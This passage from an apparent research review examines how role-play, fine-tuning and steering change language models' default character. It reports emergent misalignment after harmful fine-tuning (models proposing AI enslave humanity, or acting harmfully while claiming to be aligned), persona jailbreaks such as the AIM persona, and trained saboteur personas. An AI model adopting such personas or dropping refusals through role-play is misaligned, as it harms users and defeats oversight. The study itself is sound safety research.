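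Practice with many characters narrowed the model's range on this questionnaire, though one might expect the opposite. The training data came from fiction, which may have made the model better at writing dialogue but worse at filling in a form. Repeatedly answering "3" would then be an easy fallback.

On 131 moral dilemmas, however, CoSER-Llama's answers varied more than the original's, and E rose from 2.99 to 4.27. The model may have given the simulated people more distinct moral views (higher susceptibility) or answered more randomly (lower robustness), but E doesn't distinguish the two. Repeating each dilemma several times with the same persona would help tell them apart.

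Xiao and colleagues gave every model a persona in every test, so their results measure how well a model plays an assigned persona, not whether CoSER-Llama's own character had changed. They also did not compare CoSER-Llama with a copy of Llama trained for as long on ordinary text, which might have lost some of its range too.

### The missing control

A limited search found no study that trained one copy of a model on many characters, gave another copy the same amount of ordinary training, and compared the two without a role prompt. Suitable role-play models exist, including CoSER-Llama and those trained with Ditto, a method in which a model generates its own role-play examples, but they seem to lack a matched copy. Research on harmful fine-tuning has used such controls, for example by comparing models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code.

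Researchers already have the materials for a good control. RoleBench includes both plain reference answers and in-character answers to its general instructions. Zhu and colleagues rewrote each of a set of real classroom replies in ten personalities while keeping its meaning. With either dataset, researchers could train one copy of a model on the plain answers and another on the in-character answers. Both copies would see the same questions and much the same information, so any difference between them would be due mainly to the characters.

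Researchers could train a third copy on all the characters mixed together, with the same total number of examples, and a fourth on the same mix plus examples of answering as the assistant, which the tagged Voldemort model also had. If the third copy lost its refusals and the fourth kept them, the damage would come from leaving out the assistant examples, and developers could avoid it without giving up the role-play.

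## Harmful training data and lasting change in the default character

Research on harmful fine-tuning provides the best-documented cases of narrow training changing a model's behavior when it hasn't been asked to play a role. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one kind of harmful example, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that the model learns to answer like someone who would give bad advice, and its default character then becomes more like that person.

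### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw (as described in Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). According to Nature Asia, a news site run by Nature's publisher, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including one that proposed AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none.

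Further training alone doesn't explain this. When Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment, GPT-4o's alignment score (out of 100) fell from 93.2 to 67.7 after training on insecure code, but rose to 95.7 after training on the same amount of secure code. In Qwen3-235B, secure code also lowered the score, from 93.1 to 82.1, but insecure code lowered it further, to 61.0.

In another control, users asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. As described earlier, this mostly prevented the broad change. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the models still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on ordinary requests, and that a system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class brought back some misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 0.6% in standard tests and 7.3% when the prompt resembled the training. Explicitly requesting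 insecure code seems to have confined the change to similar prompts more than prevented it, much as tags confined Voldemort.

The effect of harmful training data varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.57 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.31, but the two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 0.08 and 0.001. Models trained on matched harmless data hardly changed. The models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on Betley's original eight questions.

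Newer models can still become misaligned. Domingues and colleagues used a low learning rate, and they suspect that their method barely reached Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used a learning rate five times as high and trained Qwen3.6-27B only on wrong answers to school maths problems. The model then gave misaligned answers more than 60% of the time.

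### A darker default character

According to the persona selection model, training on insecure code makes the assistant more like a malicious person. Wang and colleagues looked for a representation of such a person in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 2.1 million features, and identified the 1,000 whose activation rose most after training on bad advice. They then steered the model with each of these to see which affected its behaviour.

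The most powerful feature was the "toxic persona". It was most active on speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona in chats. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed those answers. Several of the next strongest features concerned sarcasm. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model misbehaved in tests.

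Wang and colleagues found the same kind of change without giving a model any text to copy. They used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, so the model received only scores, but it still became misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, whereas the original model often mentioned answering as ChatGPT. The researchers infer that the training draws on a character the model had already learned in pretraining.

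In a follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features whose activation fell most after bad-advice training. The feature with the largest drop was most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring it cut misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model. Suppressing such features in the original model did much less to cause misalignment than restoring this one did to reduce it, so they seem to be only part of what protects the default character.

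The post speculates that training a model to adopt any other persona suppresses the default one. The argument about role-play depends on this mechanism, but the experiments covered only harmful training. *Many Are My Names* found that prompted personas kept a core of assistant features, though a prompt doesn't change the weights. Someone could test this by measuring this one feature, with no role prompt, before and after training a model to play a harmless character.

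In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared training on a character with training on incorrect advice. They had GPT-5 answer thousands of questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an "evil assistant", then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on its answers. These models became far more misaligned than models trained on incorrect advice. They also kept their scores on a general knowledge test, while models trained on incorrect advice scored lower than before.

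This supports the persona account less than it seems to. GPT-5 had instructions to show malice and cause suffering, so the evil answers were much more harmful than the incorrect ones. Going from malicious answers about headaches to malicious answers about car repairs is not much generalisation. The incorrect advice, which came from Wang and colleagues, caused almost no misalignment, although they had found a strong effect in GPT-4o. Model size can't be the whole reason. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained the same small Llama model on subtly harmful advice from another collection and got misaligned answers 23% to 27% of the time.

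Models trained on harmful data often differ in how they misbehave and in whether they describe themselves as misaligned, which is evidence against the idea that such training selects a single dark persona. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful recommendations. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while identifying as aligned AI systems. A test based only on how a model describes itself would miss the problem in the second group.

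The broad change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after its training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the habit of writing insecure code can evidently outlast the change in character, because later in this training the model given health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one given secure code.

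### Personas that lose their detail

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and keep each one consistent. They call this persona-model collapse. They had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B each answer the moral questionnaire described earlier as 100 personas, before and after training on secure or insecure code.

| Measure | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
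|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in robustness (R), all four models | – | −60% | −75% |
| GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Cases in which GPT-4o's repeated ratings differed by at least 4 points, out of 3,000 | 0 | 2 | 109 |

Susceptibility (S), the difference between personas, rose by an average of 70% after training on insecure code. This is compatible with a collapse, because personas can differ more while each has a cruder view. For example, a general's rating of respect for authority might rise from 4 to 5 while a musician's falls from 2 to 0. Costa and Vicente interpret the results this way, as personas losing nuance in their opinions.

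About four-fifths of the lost steadiness also appeared in the secure-code control, where the training was harmless, so a study that trained a model on role-play and found a 60% fall in R could not attribute the fall to the role-play. The kind of instability is more informative. When a model's repeated ratings disagreed, they usually differed by one point after secure-code training but often by two or more after insecure-code training, which is enough to turn mild agreement into disagreement.

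The damage also depends on how intensively researchers train the model. With gentler training settings and three other harmful datasets, S rose by only 4% to 16% in two Qwen models. R fell by 38% to 47%, compared with 26% after training on good medical advice.

General incompetence probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's results. On a task that required looking up a number in a shuffled table and replying in the same format, all three versions answered correctly 300 times out of 300. Incompetence is harder to rule out for Qwen3. After training on secure code, judges rated the coherence of its open-ended answers at 45.6 out of 100, down from 98.8. This was lower than its score after training on insecure code.

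Costa and Vicente then looked for a collapse inside Qwen3. They prompted each version with 1,000 personas and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt. If personas differ from one another in many independent ways, their activations should spread out in many directions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

Here λ_i is the variance of the persona activations along direction i. If there are four directions, each with a variance of 4, PR is 16²/64 = 4. If one has a variance of 13 and the others have 1 each, the total is the same, but PR falls to 16²/172, or about 1.5. The personas still differ, but mostly along one direction, such as from gentle to harsh.

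At the last layer, PR was 10.5% lower than in the original model after training on insecure code, and about 3.5% lower after training on secure code. A shift towards evil could explain the fall only if it moved some personas more than others, because moving them all the same distance would leave PR unchanged. The difference between the two trained versions at the last layer might not recur, since each was trained only once and they differed by only half a percentage point when averaged over all 94 layers.

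There is less evidence about the default character. When the models answered the questionnaire with no role, most of the insecure-code versions rated all the moral concerns highly, and more evenly than the original models did. The original models rated care and fairness low when told to play toxic characters, so harmful training had not simply put the models in one of those roles. But questionnaires predict models' behaviour poorly, and a malicious character might well claim to care about fairness.

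If Costa and Vicente are right, harmful training worsened both these models' default character and their imitations of other people. The comparison with language learners suggests a trade-off instead, in which a model gets better at imitating others as its own character becomes less firm.

### Generalisation by similarity

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that neither a persona nor its collapse is needed to predict where a model will misbehave. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, chosen because a model could plausibly give a harmful answer to each. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each prompt was from the training data:

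d = 1 − cos(h, c)

Here h is the original model's activation for the prompt, and c is the average activation for the prompts in the training data. They then trained the model and had GPT-5.4 score how evil its answers were. Answers tended to be more evil when the prompt was closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before training.

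The figure makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them in sets of up to 20, and correlated the sets' averages, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, though the pattern held in many layers.

Li and colleagues argue against the persona account by comparing trained models with models that were told to be evil. On a broader set of 2,000 prompts, the average correlation was −0.75 for four models trained on insecure code and −0.08 for the same models with an evil system prompt. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona.

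That conclusion seems right, but a persona can influence some conversations more than others. A system prompt is present in every conversation, so there is little reason to expect its effect to depend on distance from the training data. A persona learned from medical advice could appear mainly when someone asks for advice. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which trained habits stayed tied to prompts that moved a model far from its default. Models also varied widely around the −0.08, from −0.66 for Olmo 3.1 to +0.69 for Gemma 3.

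Distance predicts where misbehaviour will appear but not what form it will take. It doesn't explain why a model trained on flawed code would recommend enslaving people rather than just give careless answers. The persona account offers an explanation, since a programmer who writes flawed code out of malice might also want to enslave people. So both accounts could be partly right.

Li and colleagues' other experiments are stronger evidence against a single evil character. In each of several trained models, they extracted the direction in activation space that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. In Olmo, the directions from the models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from the medical and insecure-code models were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5%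 to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the same harmful content as either a request for advice or a request to complete some code, and the code versions produced about half as much misalignment. Most of the test questions resemble requests for advice, which would explain the difference if misalignment depends on how similar the test questions are to the training data.

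### Villain texts and answers to a user

Vetter and colleagues tested whether texts about villains can cause misalignment. They first repeated much of OpenAI's work in four open models. Adding a feature they named "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" to Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted almost never caused coherent misalignment.

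They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated such features. These documents, many from blogs and fan sites, included descriptions of fictional villains and accounts of domination and abuse. If the dark persona came from texts like these, training on more of them should strengthen it.

For three of the features, they selected 1,000 documents and had a model write a user request that each document could answer. In one version of the data, GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the web page but kept its content, tone and meaning. In another, GPT-4o-mini used the document only as a starting point for a new question and answer. The results for Gemma 3 27B with 1,000 examples were:

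| Training text | Learning rate | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 0.00001 | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 0.0001 | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New questions and answers | 0.00001 | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| New questions and answers | 0.0001 | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Gemma 2 also became misaligned after training on the new pairs based on Gemma 3's documents, and Gemma 3 became misaligned after training on those based on Gemma 2's.

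The human-written documents were also in the assistant's turn, so the model was learning to produce them as its own replies. The results therefore don't show that a model can read about villains safely as long as it doesn't speak as one. A fan page about a villain doesn't address the user or give advice, even when it follows a question, while the new answers presumably did. The effect seems to depend on whether the text works as an answer, which its position in the conversation doesn't guarantee.

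The human-written texts may also have failed to cause misalignment because training on them damaged the models' ability to answer questions before it could change their character. At the lower learning rate, neither kind of text caused much misalignment. At the higher rate, the human-written texts made the models give incoherent answers (up to 83% of them for Llama), which don't count as misaligned.

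To test how much the content mattered, Vetter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make new pairs from random web documents. At the higher learning rate, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after training on these pairs, compared with 10.4% for the villain-related documents. The figures for Gemma 2 were 3.8% and 6.3%. They conclude that content accounts for the larger share of the effect. This is true for Gemma 3, but in Gemma 2 the random documents produced more than half of the effect. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the villain-related content as with the random documents.

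### Whose answer it is

Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the question-and-answer format or GPT-4o-mini's phrasing made the difference. Phrasing can matter. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 7.3% of the time under the teaching prompt when Claude had written the training answers, but only 0.05% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them. But another model's wording isn't essential, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on their own wrong answers, and o3-mini was trained without any example answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest testing human-written answers to direct questions, which would separate the effect of the format from that of the phrasing.

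Together, the earlier worksheet and story experiments suggest that content spreads more easily when the model gives it as its own answer than when it attributes it to someone else, but that attributed content can still spread.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues add that it matters whether the model believes what it says. They sorted harmless wrong answers in maths, trivia, cooking and sport into five levels of wrongness. For maths, misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. Wang and colleagues had found slightly more misalignment from subtle errors than from obvious ones, but they treated absurd answers as incoherent, which may explain the disagreement.

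In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on one false fact at a time, using two sets of answers. For the first set, they told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training. Both sets taught the model to state the falsehood, but the second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. A truth probe suggested that models trained on the second set had come closer to believing the falsehood. Among models trained on the first set, those that kept more of their original belief were usually more misaligned (r = 0.96), with one clear exception.

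The persona account can explain this, because repeatedly saying something false makes someone a liar only if they know it is false. Similarity to the training data doesn't obviously explain it, since both sets of answers stated the same fact in reply to the same kinds of questions.

Role-play data could carry the same risk. Darwin's defence of the aether is an honest mistake when a prompt says Darwin is speaking, but training on the same words without the prompt teaches the assistant to state, in its own voice, something it has good reason to think false. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the role prompt on, so they did not test how training without it would affect the default character.

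## Jailbreaks that work through role-play

Many of the best-known jailbreaks get around a model's refusals by asking it to be someone else. Early chatbot users shared such prompts online. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a study that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, where common strategies included unrestricted personas and invented settings. Researchers later automated the writing of personas. Those early prompts are now mostly of historical interest, but why they worked affects whether a successful attack reveals anything about a model's character.

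### Three explanations

The first explanation is that the role replaces the model's default character. Refusing would then be one of the default character's habits, like politeness, and a model speaking as a smuggler would no longer have the habit of refusing.

The second is that the fiction makes the request look permitted. Novelists need smuggler characters who sound knowledgeable, and a model that helps with thrillers may treat a real request for smuggling advice as part of one. The model would still be acting as the assistant, but it would have misjudged the situation.

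The third is that the instruction to stay in role conflicts with the instruction to refuse. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests, and an attack creates a situation where the model can't do both. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* summarises earlier research that attributes jailbreaks partly to this kind of conflict and partly to safety training that doesn't cover everything a model can do. That gap in safety training could also contribute to displacement, if a model has practised refusing as an assistant but rarely in other roles.

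These explanations lead to different predictions. If the role displaces the default character, a persona alone should be enough to produce harmful answers, and restoring the default character should reduce them even if the prompt stays the same. If the fiction makes the request look permitted, a story should work without a persona, and the model may stop treating the request as harmful. If instructions compete, the model should still recognise the harm, and whether it complies should depend heavily on how firmly the prompt tells it to stay in role. The Voldemort experiments partly support this last prediction, since the model acted on his values mainly when the prompt told it to answer everything in character.

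### Whether the model still recognises harm

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked for internal signs that four small open models recognized harmful requests. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one with the same topic and form, then presented both either plainly or inside a role-play prompt. Refusal rates for the plain harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%, depending on the model and test set. With role-play, no rate exceeded 10.4%. Role-play may not explain the whole drop, because for three of the models the plain requests came with a system message describing a helpful assistant and the role-play versions did not.

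The researchers then compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at two points in the prompt. If r is the difference between the two averages for plain requests, and δ is the difference under role-play, then

ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

estimates how much of the original distinction remains. A value near 1 means that it is about as strong as before, and a value near 0 means that little of it is left.

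On one test set, when role-play had overcome a refusal, ρ was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request itself but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the reply. When the model still refused, ρ just before the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. The models seem to have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones without acting on the difference.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the second explanation, in which the story hides the harm. But a model could classify a request as dangerous and still treat it as acceptable in a thriller. These models also process text from left to right, so their activations at the request can't reflect any instructions that come after it.

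Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations just before the reply to restore the missing difference. This made the models refuse again, and with the best settings they did so in every case, but the researchers had chosen those settings using the same requests. In a later experiment, related edits raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edits may therefore have strengthened refusal in general more than they restored a judgement about harm.

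The researchers also divided their role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario, and instructions about the task and the answer. On average, adding the instructions to the scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 53.7 points, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points. These results fit the competing-instructions explanation better than the displacement explanation, although the rate had less room to rise once the scenario and instructions were in place. The prompts also described professional work such as historical analysis, and an analyst is close to the default character, so a persona further from the default might have had more effect.

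Other evidence suggests that stories and personas work differently. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that strengthening a model's internal refusal signal reduced the success rate of fictional framing to 16.5%, but was not enough against an adopted persona. If personas worked only by making a request look fictional, strengthening refusal should have been about as effective against them. In Falcon-Mamba, persona attacks still succeeded 79.5% of the time when only a persona signal was suppressed, but 17.5% of the time when the refusal signal was also strengthened. Combining the two was much less effective in Mistral-7B, where it reduced the success rate from 86.0% to 51.0%.

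Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a direction for a "compliant" persona to the activations of two small models. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but more than half of its answers became incoherent. Strengthening refusal at later layers partly restored refusals, but doing so at an earlier layer did not. They conclude that the model still computes the refusal but the persona stops the model from expressing it.

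Their most striking result is weaker than it appears. Removing the compliant direction restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, but they removed it at the same layer where they had added it, which cancelled the change. Removing it two layers later was a more informative test, and it still restored the rate to 85.9%. They had also built the direction by instructing the models to be compliant, so it may represent an instruction to obey more than it represents a character.

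### Pushing a model towards its default character

A better test of displacement is to change how close a model is to its default character without changing the prompt. Lu and colleagues did this by steering three models along the Assistant Axis. They used 1,100 combinations of a harmful persona and a question, covering 44 kinds of harm. With the personas, the models gave harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% for the same questions without a persona.

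Steering towards the default character significantly reduced harmful answers, and steering away from it increased them slightly. Lu and colleagues only graph each model's steered rates, but a later paper, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, gives exact figures for one of the three models, Qwen 3 32B. It combined 315 harmful requests with the Machiavellian persona AIM in each of nine languages.

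| Qwen 3 32B under the persona attack | Clear and useful help with the harmful request |
|---|---|
| Steered towards the default character | 22.9% |
| Not steered | 51.1% |
| Steered away from the default character | 57.7% |

Steering the model away from its default may have had less effect because the persona had already moved it most of the way. The steering was also weaker in that direction than towards the default.

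These results support displacement, because steering changed neither the story nor the instructions. Steering towards the default also seems to do more than strengthen refusal. Lu and colleagues found only a slight increase in refusals, and only in some models. More often, the model answered the question harmlessly. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist, it recommended vandalism against businesses that harm the environment. When steered towards its default character, it recommended boycotts instead. Zhong and Li also found that the refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis in their two models, with cosines of −0.12 and −0.06.

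But their compliant direction was also nearly perpendicular to the axis. So a model may be able to stop refusing without moving far from its default character, at least as the axis measures it.

Lu and colleagues also steered the models as they played 50 harmless roles, such as lawyer and debugger. The models often still described themselves as AI while in these roles, but they claimed to be the character more often when steered away from the default. Asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience.

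The difference between attack success with and without a persona overstates how many refusals the personas removed, because some of the questions are harmless by themselves. For example, the ordinary assistant has no reason to refuse a question about how to reduce overhead costs. That question would lead to harmful advice only if the model were playing a business owner who evades taxes.

In the study of languages, Qwen's default state was closer to the role-playing end of the English axis in languages with less text online, which could help explain why earlier research found that jailbreaks worked better in those languages. But Qwen also played roles less convincingly in them. It fully took on the role in 37.9% of answers in the languages with the least text, compared with 82.4% in those with the most. Its position on the axis may therefore reflect a poorly developed assistant character in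 those languages more than a readiness to take on other roles.

### How ordinary roles affect other attacks

A role can also change a model's resistance to jailbreaks when the role isn't part of the attack. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested seven open models released in 2023 and 2024. They used three automated methods to prepare jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests without a persona. They then reused the jailbreaks after giving each model a system prompt describing someone with one of the Big Five personality traits.

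In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona made the attack more successful. Without an attack, no model gave a harmful answer under any of the personas.

A persona's effect on the attack success rate varied with both the model and the attack. Under one attack, an extraverted persona raised the rate from 2% to 16% in Llama-2-7B but lowered it from 90% to 38% in Llama-3.1-8B. A conscientious persona raised the rate for that attack from 2% to 58% in Llama-2-7B but made no difference in the larger Llama-2-13B. The conscientious persona had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B under the other two attacks.

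Park and colleagues then tried 15 role prompts that users had shared online. In Llama-2-13B, the baseline attack success rate was 14%, and the prompts changed it by between −10 and +50 percentage points. The table shows six of the roles.

| Role | Attack success, Llama-2-7B | Attack success, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 14% |
| Philosophy tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Creative writing coach | 86% | 48% |
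| Executive assistant | 10% | 38% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |
| Frontend developer | 68% | 6% |
| Performance engineer | 20% | 4% |

All 15 roles made the smaller model easier to attack, including three that made the larger one harder to attack. Across the roles, the two models' results are almost uncorrelated (about −0.09, calculated from the published rates). This is strong evidence against the simple explanation that some characters are naturally cautious and others are easily led.

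The persona's meaning still matters when the model and the attack stay the same. Park and colleagues reworded each of the five personality prompts ten times and tested the rewordings on Llama-2-13B. The traits kept the same order when ranked by average attack success rate, and the trait accounted for about 74% of the variation. But wording could change whether a persona seemed to help the model resist attacks. The original agreeable persona lowered attack success from 14% to 6%, but its rewordings raised it to an average of 18.4%.

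Some of these figures rest on few cases. The 14% baseline is 7 requests out of 50, and the largest fall is 5 requests. The conscientious persona's effect on Llama-2-7B also appeared in a larger set of 520 requests from the same collection, where the success rate rose from 1.5% to 53.9%. But on two other collections, the attack never succeeded against that model, with or without a persona.

None of the three explanations accounts for these results well. A data analyst is hardly a different character from the assistant, and the role prompts contained no story to excuse the request. Park and colleagues suggest that safety training may not carry over equally well to every context. They also trained a probe to separate successful attacks from failed ones. Under the personality prompts, the models' average position on the probe closely followed attack success (r = 0.94), but the correlation fell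 to 0.61 when they applied the probe to the users' role prompts. The probe helps predict which roles make a model vulnerable but doesn't show why.

### Current frontier models

None of these experiments tested a current frontier model. The largest model tested was Llama 3.3 70B, so the success rates of 65% to 88% are weak evidence of how often persona attacks work on the leading systems of late 2026.

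Newer models could be either more resistant to these jailbreaks or less. In the Personascope tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was much harder than Llama to talk out of its identity, so its identity might also be harder to displace with a jailbreak. But *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites research in which stronger models were sometimes more susceptible to persuasion.

A single jailbreak rate in a company's safety report wouldn't show whether training a model to imitate other perspectives weakens its character. The company would need to report role-play attacks separately from other attacks and test the same requests without a role. It would also need to test the model without external filters, because filters can block harmful answers and make a product hard to misuse even if its model easily abandons its character.

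### What this says about role-play training

A successful persona attack shows that a role can override the default character's refusals while the model is playing it, but not that learning to play roles caused the weakness. The experiments used ordinary chat models, which had learned to write as criminals and liars from the fiction in their pretraining data. The weakness could come from that pretraining, from training to follow instructions, or from safety training that included too few examples of refusing in character. Developers may also have included role-play in post-training, but none of these studies compared models trained with and without it.

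In *Beware of Your Po!*, at least one model, Gemma, already rarely refused requests that used the AIM persona before any role-play fine-tuning. LLaMA lost its resistance to AIM after such training, which is better evidence of erosion, but that experiment had no benign control.

Researchers could repeat the jailbreak experiment with a model trained to role-play, and compare persona attacks with attacks that assign no role. If role-play training weakens the default character in particular, it should raise the success rate of persona attacks the most.

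## Training and steering that hold a character in place

Role-play jailbreaks exploit a model's ability to speak as someone else. Developers can't simply remove this ability, because novelists, teachers and game designers need it. Developers instead want a model that can play many characters and still keep its own. Researchers have tried several ways to achieve this, including one that is itself a kind of imitation training.

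Steadiness may limit a model's ability to play different characters. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) used system prompts to give several model families 16 personas, including scientists and people with different levels of education, and compared how much their scores changed on tasks with checkable answers. The scores changed least in families whose developers had rewarded them for answers that a program can verify, such as the solution to a maths problem. The families differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards. This kind of training can also make a model less faithful to a character when the user wants one, plausibly because a model that learns to give the same answer whoever it is playing also learns to take less notice of the role.

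### Writing a character into the default

AI companies have published little about how they train their assistants' characters. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of this training. They trained three small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, on 11 personas, with a separate copy of each model for each persona. The personas included a sarcastic assistant, a poetic one, one with a deep love for all living beings, and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

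The first step was to write a constitution for each persona, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous assistant's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

Next came preference training. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution in its system prompt and answered a set of prompts in character. The student model answered the same prompts with no such instruction, so its answers sounded like an ordinary assistant. Direct preference optimisation then trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. In its standard form, the method minimises

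L = −log σ( β · [ log (π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log (π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y₊ is the teacher's in-character answer and y₋ is the student's plain one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets the scale. L falls as training makes the in-character answer more likely and the plain one less likely.

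Maiya and colleagues call the last stage introspection. The student, now partly in character, wrote 10,000 texts about itself in reply to ten prompts, one of which asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, then trained on all 12,000 texts. In one of them, a Llama being trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", a detail not in its constitution.

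The student model imitates a teacher playing a role, then imitates its own writing in that role. If imitation always weakened a model's character, these models should have had very weak characters.

### Telling the model to drop the role

Maiya and colleagues tested whether a persona had become the default or was still a performance. They had the models answer 500 prompts, then repeated the prompts with added instructions to stop acting. One of the eight instructions was to ignore any notion of role-play and respond in a way "that feels true to your real identity". A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas each reply came from.

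They scored the classifier's guesses with F1, which combines two rates. Precision (P) is the share of replies labelled "sarcastic", for example, that really came from the sarcastic model, and recall (R) is the share of the sarcastic model's replies that received that label:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 1 means every guess was right. With 11 personas, random guessing would score about 0.09.

Models given only a system prompt often dropped the persona and went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the persona much better in Llama and Gemma but worked poorly in Qwen. The fine-tuned models did best on average, and introspection improved them further.

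A prompted model that drops its role when told to is behaving well, because the user has asked for its default character. The trained models were not necessarily disobeying either. If a model is now sarcastic by default, it can comply with a request for its "real identity" by replying sarcastically. The test therefore shows each model's default character, which training had changed in the trained models.

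In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, that of an ordinary assistant. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to write the next reply. Because the first reply was already in the conversation, it was easiest to continue in the same voice.

| F1 on the follow-up reply | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
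| Preference training and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The models with introspection also had more training overall, which could account for some of the gain. Even so, they kept their character despite the influence of the previous reply, the kind of influence that makes assigned roles fade in long conversations.

The training also made the three models more alike. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly offered each model two traits, told it to adopt one without naming the trait, and had a judge model infer which one it had picked. The models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution.

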